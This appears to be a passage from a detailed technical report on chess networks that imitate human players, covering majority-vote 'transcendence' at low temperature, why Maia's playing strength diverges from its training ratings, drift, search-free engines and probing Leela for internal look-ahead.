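For example, at τ = 0.5 the formula squares each probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. With scattered mistakes, the squared values are 0.16 for the good move and 0.04 for each of the three mistakes, so the good move's probability rises from 40% to 0.16/0.28, or 57%. With a shared mistake, it falls from 40% to 0.16/(0.16 + 0.36), or 31%.

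The players' average winning chance is 0.42 in both positions. Greedy imitation raises it to 0.60 in one and lowers it to 0.30 in the other. The earlier example of the queen and the pawn is like the second position, because a greedy model falls into the trap every time, while the players it copies avoid it 40% of the time.

Whether low temperature helps overall depends on how common the two kinds of position are and how much is at stake in each.

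### The chess experiment

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues trained separate networks on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500, drawn from about a billion Lichess games from January to October 2023. They call these networks ChessFormer, which is unrelated to Chessformer, the architecture behind Maia-3. Each of these Transcendence models is a transformer with 50 million parameters that receives a game only as text and generates its next move one character at a time. Its input doesn't include a picture of the board, the rules or the players' ratings.

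Zhang and Malach took their inspiration from Maia. They mention that the Maia network trained on players rated 1100 to 1200 consistently plays at around 1500.

Each Transcendence model played 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish, at temperatures from 0.001 to 1.5. At 0.001, where sampling is practically greedy, the model capped at 1000 reached a rating of about 1450 and the model capped at 1300 reached about 1500. The model capped at 1500 did not exceed its cap.

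These ratings are indirect. Three Maia bots, which have Lichess ratings, played several hundred games against the Stockfish levels. The results put the levels at 1552, 1842 and 2142, with margins of error of 45 to 59 points. The Transcendence models then got their ratings from their own games against Stockfish.

The weakest opponent was thus stronger than most of the models, and games against the other two added little information. By the Elo formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 36 points in 100 games against the weakest opponent, 9 against the next and 2 against the strongest.

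Even so, luck can't explain the main result. Against the weakest level, a player rated 1000 should score only about 4 points in 100 games, while a player rated 1450 should score about 36. A player rated 1300 should score about 19, and one rated 1500 about 43. Chance typically changes a 100-game score by about 5 points, so both models clearly did better than expected for a player rated at their cap.

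It is less certain that the models would be equally strong against people. *Mixture of Masters* (Frisoni, Molfetta and colleagues, 2026) explains that Stockfish plays badly at low levels because it adds random errors to its evaluations of the leading moves. Its mistakes therefore differ from those of a human with the same rating, and a model may be better or worse at punishing them.

Some of the improvement at low temperature may also come from reducing the network's own errors rather than the players'. Lichess games contain no illegal moves, so any illegal move is the network's error, and a model lost the game if it failed to write a legal move in five attempts. The network also errs when it gives a bad legal move more probability than the players would. Lowering the temperature suppresses unlikely moves whether they come from the network's errors or the players', so the ratings alone can't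 show how much of the gain came from reducing each kind of error.

A network that learned from no humans also plays much better at low temperature. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* gives one of Leela's networks a rating of 2268 with greedy play and 1367 with sampling at τ = 1. The ratings come from separate tournaments in which most of the opponents changed temperature too, so the gap of about 900 points is only a rough measure of the effect. The search that Leela's policy copies uses some of its rollouts on inferior moves by design, and greedy play removes those moves just as it removes human blunders.

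### A vote on characters instead of moves

The Transcendence models write moves one character at a time, so temperature acts on the probabilities of characters, which can give a different result from sharpening the probabilities of whole moves. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) prove that the two can differ in language models generally, and they call the belief that they are equivalent a common misconception.

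In chess notation, Q stands for the queen and N for a knight. Suppose a model gives one queen move a probability of 40%, each of two knight moves 25%, and moves by other pieces 10% in total. If the model greedily picks a whole move, it plays the queen move. If it greedily picks one character at a time, it starts with N, because the knight moves total 50%, and must then play one of them, even though each has a probability of 25% and the queen move has 40%.

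The crowd's vote in these models is therefore closer to a vote on which piece to move, followed by a vote on where to put it. This may help when players agree that a knight should move but disagree about where. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues don't report how often this two-step vote picks a different move than a single vote on complete moves would. Maia and Allie avoid the problem because they give each complete move its own probability.

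### A large gain in a few positions

To find out where low temperature helps, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues had the model capped at 1000 play 100 games against the weakest Stockfish level at τ = 0.001. For each move it made, they sampled 100 moves from the same model at τ = 1 and used Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning to compare them with the move played.

| Temperature | Average chance of winning | Stockfish's first choice | Among Stockfish's top five |
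|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8% | 22.6% | 56.3% |
| 0.75 | 38.8% | 25.1% | 60.4% |
| 0.001 | 40.0% | 29.6% | 66.9% |

Near-greedy play gained an average of 2.15 percentage points per move, with a margin of error of 0.17. It made little difference in most positions but added more than 5 points in a few.

This is what we would expect if weak players mostly play reasonable moves and lose games through occasional blunders. In one position from the study, Black's queen can take a bishop or a rook, but either capture loses the queen on the next move. At τ = 1, the model sometimes makes one of these captures. As the temperature falls, it consistently chooses a safe move that takes a pawn with check. The captures are tempting, as in the earlier queen example, but here the model gives the safe move a higher probability than either capture.

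The gain per move can't be converted directly into results. The games lasted 38 moves on average, and 38 gains of 2.15 points add up to 82 points. A player rated 1450 would score only about 36% against this opponent, so the model's score can't have risen by nearly that much. Stockfish's estimate assumes good play afterwards, but in these games both sides soon make more mistakes, which cancel many of the advantages.

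On average, low temperature removes more harm than it adds for players rated up to 1000, but the experiment doesn't show how many positions got worse because a popular mistake became certain. Even near-greedy play matched Stockfish's top move less than a third of the time, although many of its other moves were probably fine.

### Why the strongest model didn't improve on its players

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the failure of the model capped at 1500 to a lack of diversity in its data. They write that a player rated 1000 "can be thought of as a noisy 1500 rated player", but that a player rated 1500 is not a noisy version of one rated 2000. On this view, weak players know roughly what to do but often make mistakes, so taking a vote among them recovers what they know. To play at 2000, a model would need moves that most players at 1500 don't know to play.

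They measured diversity as the entropy of the moves people played in a position, divided by the highest value possible for the number of legal moves:

H = −Σ p(a) log₂ p(a) / log₂(number of legal moves).

H is 0 if everyone plays the same move and 1 if every legal move is equally common. Average H was highest in the data capped at 1000, lower at 1300 and lowest at 1500, which fits the explanation.

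However, the entropy measurement has to leave out most of the positions that matter. Estimating entropy requires many people to have faced the same position, and Zhang, Zhu and colleagues used only positions with more than 100 recorded moves. About 3,000 positions in each dataset qualified, mainly from the opening and the endgame. Between about move 16 and the endgame, most positions occur only once, and many of the tactical blunders that a vote is supposed to remove happen in these positions.

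High entropy also doesn't imply that a vote will help. If players divide equally among four good opening moves, the entropy is high but greedy play gains nothing. The gain depends on how players' mistakes are distributed, and entropy doesn't distinguish good moves from bad ones.

With only three models, it is hard to separate diversity from other explanations. All three ended up rated between 1450 and 1500, which could mean that small networks playing from text alone can't get much further. Frisoni and colleagues' results count against a limit set by size, because a network of this size became considerably stronger with different training. The researchers started with the three published Transcendence models and a fourth model of the same size, which had been trained on Lichess games with no rating cap. They then trained copies of each further on the games of individual grandmasters. Copies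 of the models with higher caps did slightly better against Stockfish, and copies of the uncapped model did much better.

In a simpler experiment, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues varied the experts' diversity directly. They invented a task with 10 possible answers and a known correct rule, then created five experts, each using a randomly distorted copy of the rule. A model trained on 10,000 answers from these experts beat the best of them when the distortions were large and the temperature was low. This supports the theory, but the distortions were independent by design, so the experiment can't show whether real experts' errors are independent.

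The same researchers found that language models with 163 million to 7 billion parameters answered questions about Wikipedia passages more accurately at lower temperatures. This shows that low temperature reduces errors, but not that the models outperformed the people who wrote their training data, because nobody knows how well those people would have done on the test.

### When the crowd is wrong

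A majority vote can't correct a mistake that most of the voters make. Programmable Mutter's *When AIs outperform the experts that train them, is that AGI?*, a newsletter commentary on the chess experiment, says the method should work as long as mediocre players' errors aren't highly correlated. It compares the effect to Francis Galton's example of people guessing an ox's weight at a fair, where the average guess was likely to beat the individual ones. One reader replied that training data can contain a mistaken orthodoxy, and that part of intelligence is being able to escape it.

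How much a crowd helps can be calculated for numerical forecasts. If n forecasters are equally accurate and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, the variance of their average error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

where σ² is the variance of one forecaster's error. As the crowd grows, the second term disappears and the typical error shrinks to √ρ times that of one person. According to *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), correlations among human forecasters are usually between 0.1 and 0.3, so a large crowd would have about 32 to 55% of an individual's error. The same study found an average correlation of 0.77 among three language models on 568 questions. Even a very large group of forecasters with errors that similar would keep 88% of the error.

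The Transcendence experiments don't include a comparable figure for chess players, but the success of the models capped at 1000 and 1300 suggests that weak players' mistakes vary enough for voting to help on balance.

Low-temperature sampling also discards good moves that the model rates almost as likely as its top choice. *Beyond Search-Imitation* tested one of Leela's networks on 100,000 chess puzzles. In 71% of the puzzles it failed, the correct move was its second choice. Greedy play would always miss these moves, while sampling at τ = 1 would sometimes find them. A greedy human-move predictor would have the same problem whenever the best move is slightly less popular than a mistake.

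When a majority vote is wrong, the right answer often has almost no support. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, had three language models answer 150 competition mathematics questions 16 times each and took each model's most common answer to each question. That answer was right 78.4% of the time. When it was wrong, the correct answer appeared among the 16 in only 43% of cases. In the rest, no method of choosing among those answers could have succeeded. Repeated attempts by one model probably share more errors than answers from different people would.

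Zhang, Zhu and colleagues write that their results provide no evidence that a model can find solutions beyond a human expert, and they describe the effect as "just denoising of errors". A Transcendence model that plays at 1450 may therefore do no deeper planning than the players it copies. Each of its moves can be one that many players rated 1000 would choose, and its advantage can come entirely from choosing such moves more consistently.

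Later work often treats the effect as established. Badanin (2026), for example, cites it in *CHSM8* and has a 210-million-parameter chess model always play its most probable move. The model learned from players rated 1800 and above and scored 1837 on Stockfish's rating scale. That scale isn't comparable with Lichess ratings, so the score doesn't show whether the model outplays the people it copies.

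### Other ways to surpass the teachers

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with three of the same authors, distinguishes three ways for a model to outperform its sources: skill denoising (the removal of scattered errors), skill selection and skill generalization. The researchers tested each with language models trained on invented facts about fictional people and places, so they could decide exactly what each simulated expert knew.

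In the denoising experiment, each expert knew a random share of the facts and made independent errors on the rest. With 100 experts who each knew 20% of the facts, the model answered more than 80% of questions correctly under greedy decoding. At a temperature of 1, its accuracy was close to a single expert's.

Skill selection doesn't need a low temperature, and it can work even when people share mistakes, provided they contribute more data on the subjects they know. Suppose two players have different favourite openings, and each has a 0.5 chance of winning in positions from their own favourite and 0.3 in positions from the other player's. On a test with equal numbers of positions from each opening, each player averages 0.4. If 90% of the recorded moves in each opening come from the player who prefers it, a perfect imitator at τ = 1 copies that player 90% of the time and averages 0.9 × 0.5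 + 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.48.

This doesn't contradict the earlier proof, which assumed that all players are equally likely to have faced each position. Abreu and colleagues show that a perfect imitator of two experts can surpass both at τ = 1 only if each expert tends to supply more of the data where that expert does better. In their experiments, models trained on experts who each knew 1% or 10% of the facts came close to perfect accuracy, as long as there were enough experts and the experts wrote mostly about what they knew.

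Frisoni and colleagues tried to build this kind of selection into a chess model. They argue that training on everyone's games together blurs individual styles and suppresses rare but effective moves. Their system combines networks trained on five different grandmasters and learns which to rely on in each position. Against Stockfish, it did better than the individual networks and better than a similar model trained on aggregated games. It was still far from surpassing the grandmasters, whose ratings averaged 2817. The best individual networks scored only about 60% against Stockfish's lowest level, under rules in which one illegal move lost the game.

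Skill generalization means answering questions that no single expert could answer. For example, one expert might know who founded a company and another might know where that person was born, and the model has to name the founder's birthplace. Abreu and colleagues' model got 34% of these questions right, while a simple guessing strategy got 20%. More varied wording in the training data raised the model's accuracy to 37%. Accuracy rose above 60% when the model wrote out the intermediate step. This reduces the problem to selection, because some expert knows the answer to each part.

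Chess also requires some kind of generalization. Most middlegame positions have never come up in enough games to produce a majority vote, so the network has to estimate how its players would vote from their moves in other positions. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this gap between their theory and the game. As evidence that the network can generalize, they show that it forms similar internal representations of positions with similar winning chances, even though its only inputs are the moves and results of games.

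A model can also surpass its teachers by copying them imperfectly. In weak-to-strong generalization, a student model learns from a weaker teacher's answers and outperforms it. Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse simple mathematical models in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* and identify three ways this can happen. The student may smooth over noise that its teacher had fitted too closely. Its training may favour solutions that suit the task. Or it may learn the easy part of the task from the teacher and rely on its own earlier training for the hard part. UniMaia's unexpectedly strong play below the ratings in its training data may be an example of the third.

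None of these three mechanisms requires a low temperature, because they change what the model learns instead of how it chooses its output. They also don't remove the problem of shared mistakes. According to *Trust Functions* (2026), recent theoretical results show that students inherit their teachers' systematic errors unless the structure of the data allows them to be corrected.

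## Why accurate move prediction does not guarantee matching strength

At low temperature, networks that imitate weak players tend to be stronger than those players, and networks that imitate strong players tend to be weaker. Both happen with the original Maia networks. The players they imitate are up to 800 rating points apart, but the strongest network is less than 200 points better than the weakest. This mismatch is hard to detect from move-matching accuracy.

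### How strong the Maia networks are

Three of the nine Maia networks play on Lichess as bots. According to Lichess' *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, maia1 is Maia 1100, maia5 is Maia 1500 and maia9 is Maia 1900. The bots play rated games against people, so they have ordinary Lichess ratings. In mid-2024, Lichess' *maia1* page listed a blitz rating of 1434. Lichess' *maia9* page listed 1611. Maia 1100 was therefore about 300 points stronger than the average player it imitates, and Maia 1900 was about 340 points weaker.

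Lichess listed the 1100 bot at 1454 in rapid games and 1605 in classical games, the slowest category. Each speed has its own rating pool, so the higher classical rating doesn't mean the bot plays better in slower games.

Ratings also drift as the player population changes. In *why is there rating deflation on lichess*, Lichess forum user manmanmanmanmanman observed that all three bots had lost more than 100 points in three years. Another user suggested that the bots' regular opponents had improved and learned to beat them. The gap between two bots' ratings is therefore more informative than either rating alone.

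Two tests without human opponents found even smaller gaps. The developer of the small chess engine *ChessMamba v2* had four Maia networks play each other, 200 games per pairing, and fitted ratings to these results and to games against other engines. In *Testing Maia's Puzzle Performance*, the Lichess blogger jk_182 calculated performance ratings for three of the networks from their results on 20,552 puzzles.

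| Measure | Maia 1100 | Maia 1900 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating of the players imitated | 1100–1199 | 1900–1999 | 800 |
| Lichess blitz rating, mid-2024 | 1434–1459 | 1611 | 152–177 |
| Rating from engine matches | 1288 | 1432 | 144 |
| Rating from fully solved puzzles | 1336 | 1363 | 27 |

The rows use different scales, so the differences are only roughly comparable, but on all three measures the networks are much closer in strength than the players they imitate. By the Elo formula, a player with an 800-point lead should score 99%, and one with a 144-point lead about 70%. Maia 1500 and Maia 1700 were almost exactly equal in the engine matches.

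The blogger had hoped to use the networks to grade mistakes, so that an error made by Maia 1400 but not by Maia 1500 would count as a 1400-level error. This failed because in most positions the networks either all played the right move or all missed it. Networks trained to imitate players of different skill levels may not have to be this similar. Johnson's ChessMimic networks differed far more on puzzles, although they cover a wider range of ratings and were tested on different puzzles.

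### Too strong at the bottom, too weak at the top

The Maia team explains the 1100 network's strength by saying that playing it is like playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", according to a comment under *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*. This is the majority vote described earlier. According to the project's instructions, quoted in the forum discussion *Maia Chess*, the models are generally stronger than the ratings they learned from. That is true of Maia 1100 but not of Maia 1900.

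Jacob and colleagues noted from the bots' Lichess ratings that as the networks are trained on stronger players, their strength rises much less than the players' does. They estimate that Maia 1900 falls "hundreds of Elo short" of the players it was trained to imitate, and that it is clearly weaker than they are even at low temperature. The exception is bullet, games with less than three minutes per player, in which people have little time to plan. They describe a similar shortfall in Go, where networks trained only to imitate top experts and masters have not passed a middling expert level on online servers.

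Low temperature removes blunders to which the network assigns low probability, so those blunders can't be what holds Maia 1900 back. The remaining problem must be positions where the network's most probable move is bad. In the earlier example, White's queen can take a pawn but then gets trapped. Suppose 80% of players rated 1900 see the trap and castle. If the network doesn't detect the trap, it will treat the position like the many similar ones where the pawn was safe to take, and give the capture the highest probability. A greedy model will then lose the queen every time this position arises.

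The same failure does much less harm to an imitator of weak players. If most players rated 1100 also fall into the trap, a network that misses it is no worse than they are. An imitator of weak players can therefore gain from the vote without losing much from what it misses, while an imitator of strong players gains less and loses more. This would produce the pattern in the Maia ratings, although none of these tests isolates it as the cause.

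Training one network on games at all levels doesn't necessarily make it play at the strength it is set to. *Tracking vs. Deciding* (Li and Jiang, 2026) describes a search-free transformer with 120 million parameters that learned from Lichess games at all levels and takes a rating as input. When the model played against itself with one side set to 2600 and the other to 1200, the 2600 side won 27 games to 13. That score corresponds to a lead of at most about 130 rating points, whereas a real 1,400-point lead would make even a draw rare.

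### How accuracy hides blunders

Suppose a strong player blunders on 0.5% of moves, and a model that imitates this player blunders on 2%. The chance of at least one blunder in 40 moves is

1 − 0.995⁴⁰ = 18% for the player, and

1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 55% for the model.

A model that makes extra blunders in 1.5% of positions will lose many more games, but its overall accuracy will barely change. If it would otherwise have matched 57% of the human moves in those positions, the blunders lower its overall accuracy by 0.9 percentage points. A test with a few thousand positions per rating group could easily miss a difference that small.

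A model that samples its moves may blunder without losing accuracy, because accuracy measures only how often its most probable move matches the human's. Marcus, Chessbook-1's developer, gives the example of a model that always assigns 95% probability to the right move and 5% to strange blunders. It would blunder about twice in an average game of 40 moves, but if the human always played the right move, its accuracy would be 100%.

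Puzzle-solving ability is also an unreliable guide to playing strength. *Beyond Search-Imitation* further trained a copy of one of Leela's search-free networks on puzzles alone. The copy improved more at tactics than any other version in the study but became about 260 rating points weaker in games.

Li and Jiang's experiments show that accuracy and strength can be only loosely related among imitators. They trained networks of two sizes, with two versions of each. One version learned equally from all games, and the other gave more weight to games between strong players.

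| Change | Effect on accuracy | Score in a direct match |
|---|---|---|
| From 28 to 120 million parameters | +4.35 points | 56.5% |
| More weight on strong players' games (large network) | +0.35 points | 58.5% |
| Both changes | +4.7 points | 79% |

The weighting raised accuracy only slightly, while adding parameters raised it a lot, yet the weighting improved play at least as much. The match scores are approximate because each match lasted only 100 or 200 games. They are also not very consistent with each other. Under the Elo formula, the first two results imply a score of about 65% for both changes combined, well below the actual 79%.

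Li and Jiang also checked whether models blunder in the same positions as people. They used 314,418 positions from bullet games and defined a blunder as any move that lost more than the equivalent of a pawn. Their model blundered in 49.2% of the positions where the human had blundered and in 6.6% of the others. Maia-2's rapid version did so in 43.3% and 6.6%. Both models therefore blunder far more often in positions that people find difficult.

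But positions where the human didn't blunder are far more common. Li and Jiang's percentages imply that the humans blundered on about 14% of moves and their model on 12.5%, yet nearly half of the model's blunders came in positions where the human had avoided one. In positions where the human avoided an error worth more than five pawns, the rate of such errors works out to about 1.6% for their model and 1.2% for Maia-2. At those rates, their model would make at least one such error in 47% of 40-move games, and Maia-2 in 39%. The models also avoid many of the humans' worst mistakes, so these errors don't translate directly into lost rating points. But they show that a model can blunder about as often as people do and still lose games through errors that people would avoid.

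### Drifting away from the training games

Accuracy tests take their positions from human games, so the model's prediction for one position doesn't affect which position comes next. In a real game, the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

A network learns most reliably about positions like those in its training data. After a move that no strong player would make, a model imitating strong players may face a position that resembles few in their games. Its next move is then more likely to be a mistake, which takes the game further from the training data. Researchers call this problem covariate shift, or drift.

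Suppose a model errs on 2% of moves in familiar positions and on 10% in unfamiliar ones, and that its first error makes the rest of the game unfamiliar. Without drift, it would make an average of 0.8 errors in 40 moves. With drift, it makes 1.8. A test on human positions would find only the 2% rate and miss more than half of the errors. (These numbers are invented.)

*Beyond Search-Imitation* describes the same mismatch in networks that imitate an engine. Leela's network learned from games in which the engine searched before every move. When it plays without search, it is weaker and reaches different positions from those in the training games. The paper's remedy is to train the network further on games it plays against itself without search, so that it learns from the positions it reaches. That works when the aim is to win, but a model trained to imitate people can't learn from self-play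 what they would do in those positions.

Li and Jiang looked for drift in 1,000 games that each of their models played against itself. They marked the point in each game, if any, at which severe errors suddenly became more common and stayed so. Their early model had such a point in 63.2% of games, at a median of move 26. Their final model had one in 19.5% of games, at a median of move 31. Li and Jiang attribute this lasting increase in severe errors to errors compounding.

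The sharpness of the jump is weak evidence that errors compound. Because the games are lined up at the point where a bad stretch began, a jump would appear even if bad stretches came about by chance. Complicated positions could also cause several errors in a row without any drift. The difference between the two models is more informative, because it shows that a stronger network breaks down less often and later.

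They also offer a rough formula for how long a model stays on familiar ground. If the number of different positions a game can reach multiplies by b with each move, and the training set contains N games, the average number of training examples per position falls as N/bᵗ. It reaches the minimum k that the model needs after

t* = log(N/k) / log b

moves. If b is 1.5, doubling the number of games extends t* by only log 2/log 1.5, or 1.7 moves. The formula treats all positions as equally hard and equally likely, and ignores the network's ability to generalise, so Li and Jiang use it to explain the general pattern and not to predict individual games.

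Drift also affects which games a model should learn from. Li and Jiang trained a small network on games by strong players only (rated at least 2500 in bullet or 2200 in blitz), plus puzzles and other material. Its accuracy was 3.8 points higher in the opening than that of a network trained on players of all levels, but 3.6 points lower in the middlegame and 6.4 points lower in the endgame, and it lost a match against that network. Weak players' games contain the messy positions that a model may have to handle after its own mistakes.

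Some of this damage is specific to the model's design. Li and Jiang's model receives only the list of moves and must infer where the pieces are, and the network trained on strong players' games attempted illegal moves almost twice as often. Maia receives the board directly, so it can't make this kind of error about where the pieces are, but it can still reach positions unlike those in its training data.

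### The ceiling on accuracy

People choose different moves in the same position, so prediction accuracy has a ceiling below 100%. If 60% of players at some level would take a pawn, 30% would castle and 10% would do something else, the best prediction is taking the pawn, which is right 60% of the time. The ceiling is the most popular move's share, averaged across all test positions.

Researchers can't measure this ceiling directly, since most positions occur only once. Comparing two people's moves in the same positions would underestimate it. In the example, two players chosen at random would agree only 46% of the time (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²), assuming that the last 10% all choose the same move.

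In October 2025, the developer of Chessbook guessed in *Improving in chess is hard* that models could predict at most around 60% of human moves. By September 2026, models were matching more than 60% of moves by players rated above 2200. Strong players agree with each other more, so the limit is higher for them. The limit also depends on the information the model is given, because earlier moves, the clock or the player's identity can explain choices that would otherwise look random.

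An accuracy of 57% might therefore be close to the limit or well below it. Accuracy is also less useful for comparing models near the limit, because good predictors usually agree on the most popular move and differ only in the probabilities they assign.

A common measure of those probabilities is the geometric mean of the probability the model gave to each human move. This is the inverse of perplexity, so 25% corresponds to a perplexity of 4. In the example, a model that gives the three moves their true probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% scores 41%. An overconfident model that gives them 90%, 5% and 5% scores 28%, although both models have an accuracy of 60%.

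A model scores better on this measure if it accurately predicts how often people deviate from the most popular move, which matters for a bot that samples its moves. But rare blunders barely change the score. If a model would score 28% without blunders, assigning 0.5% of its probability to moves that nobody plays lowers the score to 27.9%, and assigning 2% lowers it to 27.4%. The logarithmic loss also ignores the quality of moves, so giving 2% too much probability to a move that loses the queen affects the score no more than giving 2% too much to an equally rare but harmless pawn move.

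### A test of three recent models

Marcus' comparison of Maia-3, Allie 2.0 and Chessbook-1 also breaks down the blitz results by rating, with 4,000 positions in each group. The test games are from September 2026, and none of the models had trained on games from that month. Each table cell gives accuracy, then the average probability the model assigned to the human's move.

| Rating of player | Maia-3 | Allie 2.0 | Chessbook-1 |
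|---|---|---|---|
| 600–1000 | 48.1%, 19.4% | 48.5%, 19.8% | 46.9%, 18.9% |
| 1400–1800 | 55.5%, 25.6% | 55.3%, 26.0% | 54.9%, 25.2% |
| 2200–2400 | 60.6%, 31.5% | 60.8%, 31.9% | 61.3%, 31.7% |
| 2600 and above | 62.6%, 33.8% | 62.7%, 33.5% | 63.5%, 32.6% |
| All groups | 57.3%, 27.6% | 57.5%, 27.9% | 57.3%, 27.3% |
| Grade for matching strength (out of 100) | 56 | 48 | 81 |

The models predict human moves almost equally well but differ widely in strength. Allie 2.0 has the highest overall accuracy and the lowest grade for strength. The two prediction measures, accuracy and the probability assigned to the human's move, can also rank the models differently. For players rated 2600 and above, Chessbook-1 has the highest accuracy but assigns the lowest probability to the human's move, though the margin of error for accuracy in each group is 0.8 to 1.0 points.

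Marcus reports that Maia-3, like the original Maia, plays too strongly at low ratings. Poor prediction of weak players can't be the cause, because Maia-3 predicts players rated below 1000 slightly better than Chessbook-1 does. Allie 2.0 matches strength worse than Chessbook-1, even though it is better at predicting who will win and at playing like a human in time scrambles, with grades of 99 for both.

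Marcus built one of the three models and chose the tests and the grading scale, so Chessbook-1's lead in strength needs independent confirmation. The near-tie in prediction is easier to trust, since a developer has little reason to understate their own model's advantage.

### Missing search or a poor training signal

Adding search to the Maia networks made them much stronger, and Zhang and colleagues used adaptive search to reduce Allie's average strength error to 49 points. But search can make up for something a network could have learned with better training, so these gains don't show that search-free imitators of strong players are weak because they lack search.

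The best-known evidence for this is Ruoss and colleagues' *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). Their network is a transformer with 270 million parameters. According to Li and Jiang, it learned to predict Stockfish's evaluation of each possible move and reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 without search. Ruoss and colleagues also tested a network that chooses moves from a policy, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), but achieved their main result by learning evaluations.

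The network evaluates every legal move and plays the one it rates highest. *Beyond Search-Imitation* calls this a one-ply value lookup. This is slightly more than reading a move from a policy, but it doesn't explore any replies, so the network has to recognise a trap without playing it out.

A network learns much more about traps from Stockfish's evaluations than from human games. A game between strong players might show White castling, but not what would have happened if the queen had taken a poisoned pawn. Stronger players fall into such traps less often, so their games show the refutation less often. A network trained to imitate them has to infer the danger from the fact that they avoid the capture, whereas one trained on evaluations learns directly that the capture loses and by how much.

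Ruoss and colleagues' result therefore shows that a network can play far above Maia 1900's level without searching during play. But Stockfish searched to produce the training targets, so the result doesn't show that search is unnecessary altogether. Monroe and colleagues likewise say that search-free transformers can reach grandmaster strength if they learn from strong engines.

The comparison with Ruoss and colleagues' network doesn't prove that the training signal limits Maia's strength, because their network is many times larger than any of the original Maia networks and differs from them in architecture and data. Engine evaluations also wouldn't solve the calibration problem by themselves. Li and Jiang point out that the network's errors don't resemble human errors, and a good imitation of a player rated 1900 needs that player's weaknesses as well as their strengths.

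The rating of 2895 also depends heavily on the opponents. *Beyond Search-Imitation* notes that the same network was rated 2299 in a tournament against engines. The two rating scales aren't equivalent, so the gap of about 600 points doesn't measure a real drop in strength. Engines may still punish mistakes that people miss in blitz. Nobody has tested this or similar networks at classical time controls. Their only reported games against a person outside Lichess blitz were in a five-game exhibition against a player rated 2100.

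### A strong imitator of human games

Li and Jiang's final model is closer to Maia because it learned almost entirely from human moves. It reached a Lichess bullet rating of 2570 over 253 games (149 wins, 74 losses and 30 draws), which puts it in the top 1% of bullet players. It chooses moves by sampling from its policy at a set temperature, without search.

The model also predicts strong players' moves well. On 12,000 positions from bullet games by players rated 2100 and above, it matched 55.2% of moves, compared with 50.0% and 50.4% for the two versions of Maia-2. Part of this lead comes from using the whole game as input, while Maia-2 uses only the current position. Maia-2 was also trained on slower games than these.

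Li and Jiang made the model stronger partly by giving more weight to strong players' games in training. They kept games by players of all levels, but the strongest players' games counted up to 20 times as much as the weakest players'. This raised strong players' share of the training signal from about 5% to 45% while keeping the variety of positions that weaker players provide.

A more extreme weighting of 200 to 1, with twice as many games, produced a model that had a lower loss and made no illegal moves in testing, but played worse, particularly in endgames. It also stopped responding to the rating input, since the 2600 setting beat the 1200 setting by only 17 games to 16. Li and Jiang believe the model had lost the ability to keep track of the board, but this is hard to reconcile with their main measure of tracking, illegal moves, since it made none. The lower loss may be partly an artefact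 of the weighting, which makes strong players count for more, because their moves are easier to predict.

The training data also included between 1 and 5.8 million Lichess puzzles, whose solutions come from engine analysis rather than human play. The puzzles are a small share of the data, but they concentrate on the kind of tactics that models imitating strong players tend to miss.

The bigger limitation is that all 253 games were bullet. With one minute per player, a 40-move game allows an average of 1.5 seconds per move. This leaves the network's opponents little time to plan but doesn't weaken the network, which performs the same computation at any time control. Some opponents may also run out of time.

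The time control could matter a lot, since Jacob and colleagues found Maia 1900 clearly weaker than the players it imitates in every category except bullet. A search-free model can therefore match strong players when they have no time to calculate and still fall behind when they do. Matching them in classical games, where they can think for minutes about a single move, would be much better evidence that an imitator can do without search. Li and Jiang list longer time controls among the tests that would strengthen their claims.

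## Whether the networks look ahead internally

There is good evidence that Leela's policy network computes future moves internally in some positions, but Leela learned from the results of a search. Nobody appears to have run the same tests on the human-move predictors Maia, Maia-2, Maia-3 or Allie, so it is unknown whether they look ahead.

In the earlier example, White's queen can take a pawn, but a quiet reply then traps the queen. A network could avoid the capture by pattern recognition alone, without representing any later move, because queens that move in among enemy pieces tend to be captured. A second network, which looks ahead along one line, would represent the capture and Black's trapping reply, and lower the capture's score as a result. A third, which runs a general search, would also represent the replies to castling and other moves, compare the outcomes and look deeper where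 the comparison was close. All three networks castle, so their moves can't show which computation they used.

### Probes and patching

Researchers can train a probe to predict a future move from a network's activations, the numbers its layers compute. As with the probes on Maia-2, success doesn't show that the network uses the information, and the probe may be computing the move itself. One control is to train the same probe on a network with random weights. A stricter control is to train a probe on the board and the move about to be played instead of the activations, because a strong move often makes its follow-up easy to guess.

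Patching tests whether the network uses the information. Researchers run the network on a position and on a slightly altered copy, then replace one activation in the original run with the corresponding activation from the altered run and let the calculation continue. If the right move becomes less probable, the network's choice depended on something in that activation that differs between the two runs.

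Patching can show that an activation matters, but not what it represents. Suppose it shows that the activation at the square where a rook will later give checkmate is important. That activation might represent the rook's future move, or it might only mark a weak spot near the king, which is a fact about the current board. Patching can also miss information that the network stores in several places, because the other copies make up for the altered one. Ablation, a related method that sets an activation or connection to zero, has similar weaknesses.

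### Look-ahead in Leela's policy network

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used all three methods on a Leela network with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network is rated above 2600 on Lichess without search. Like Maia-3, it keeps separate activations for each of the 64 squares, so researchers can alter one square's activations at a time.

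In one of Jenner and colleagues' test positions, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to take it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4. They count each player's turn as a move, so the rook move is the third. They expected Leela to store information about this move at h4, because Leela calculates a move's final score from the squares where the piece starts and lands.

The test puzzles came from a set of 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with one winning move and a solution at least three moves long. Puzzles that a weaker Leela network could solve were removed, since these may not need look-ahead, as were those the main network got wrong, since it might not represent the correct line in them. About 22,500 puzzles remained. In 83% of these, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of the original puzzles.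 The evidence for look-ahead was weaker in the puzzles without this feature.

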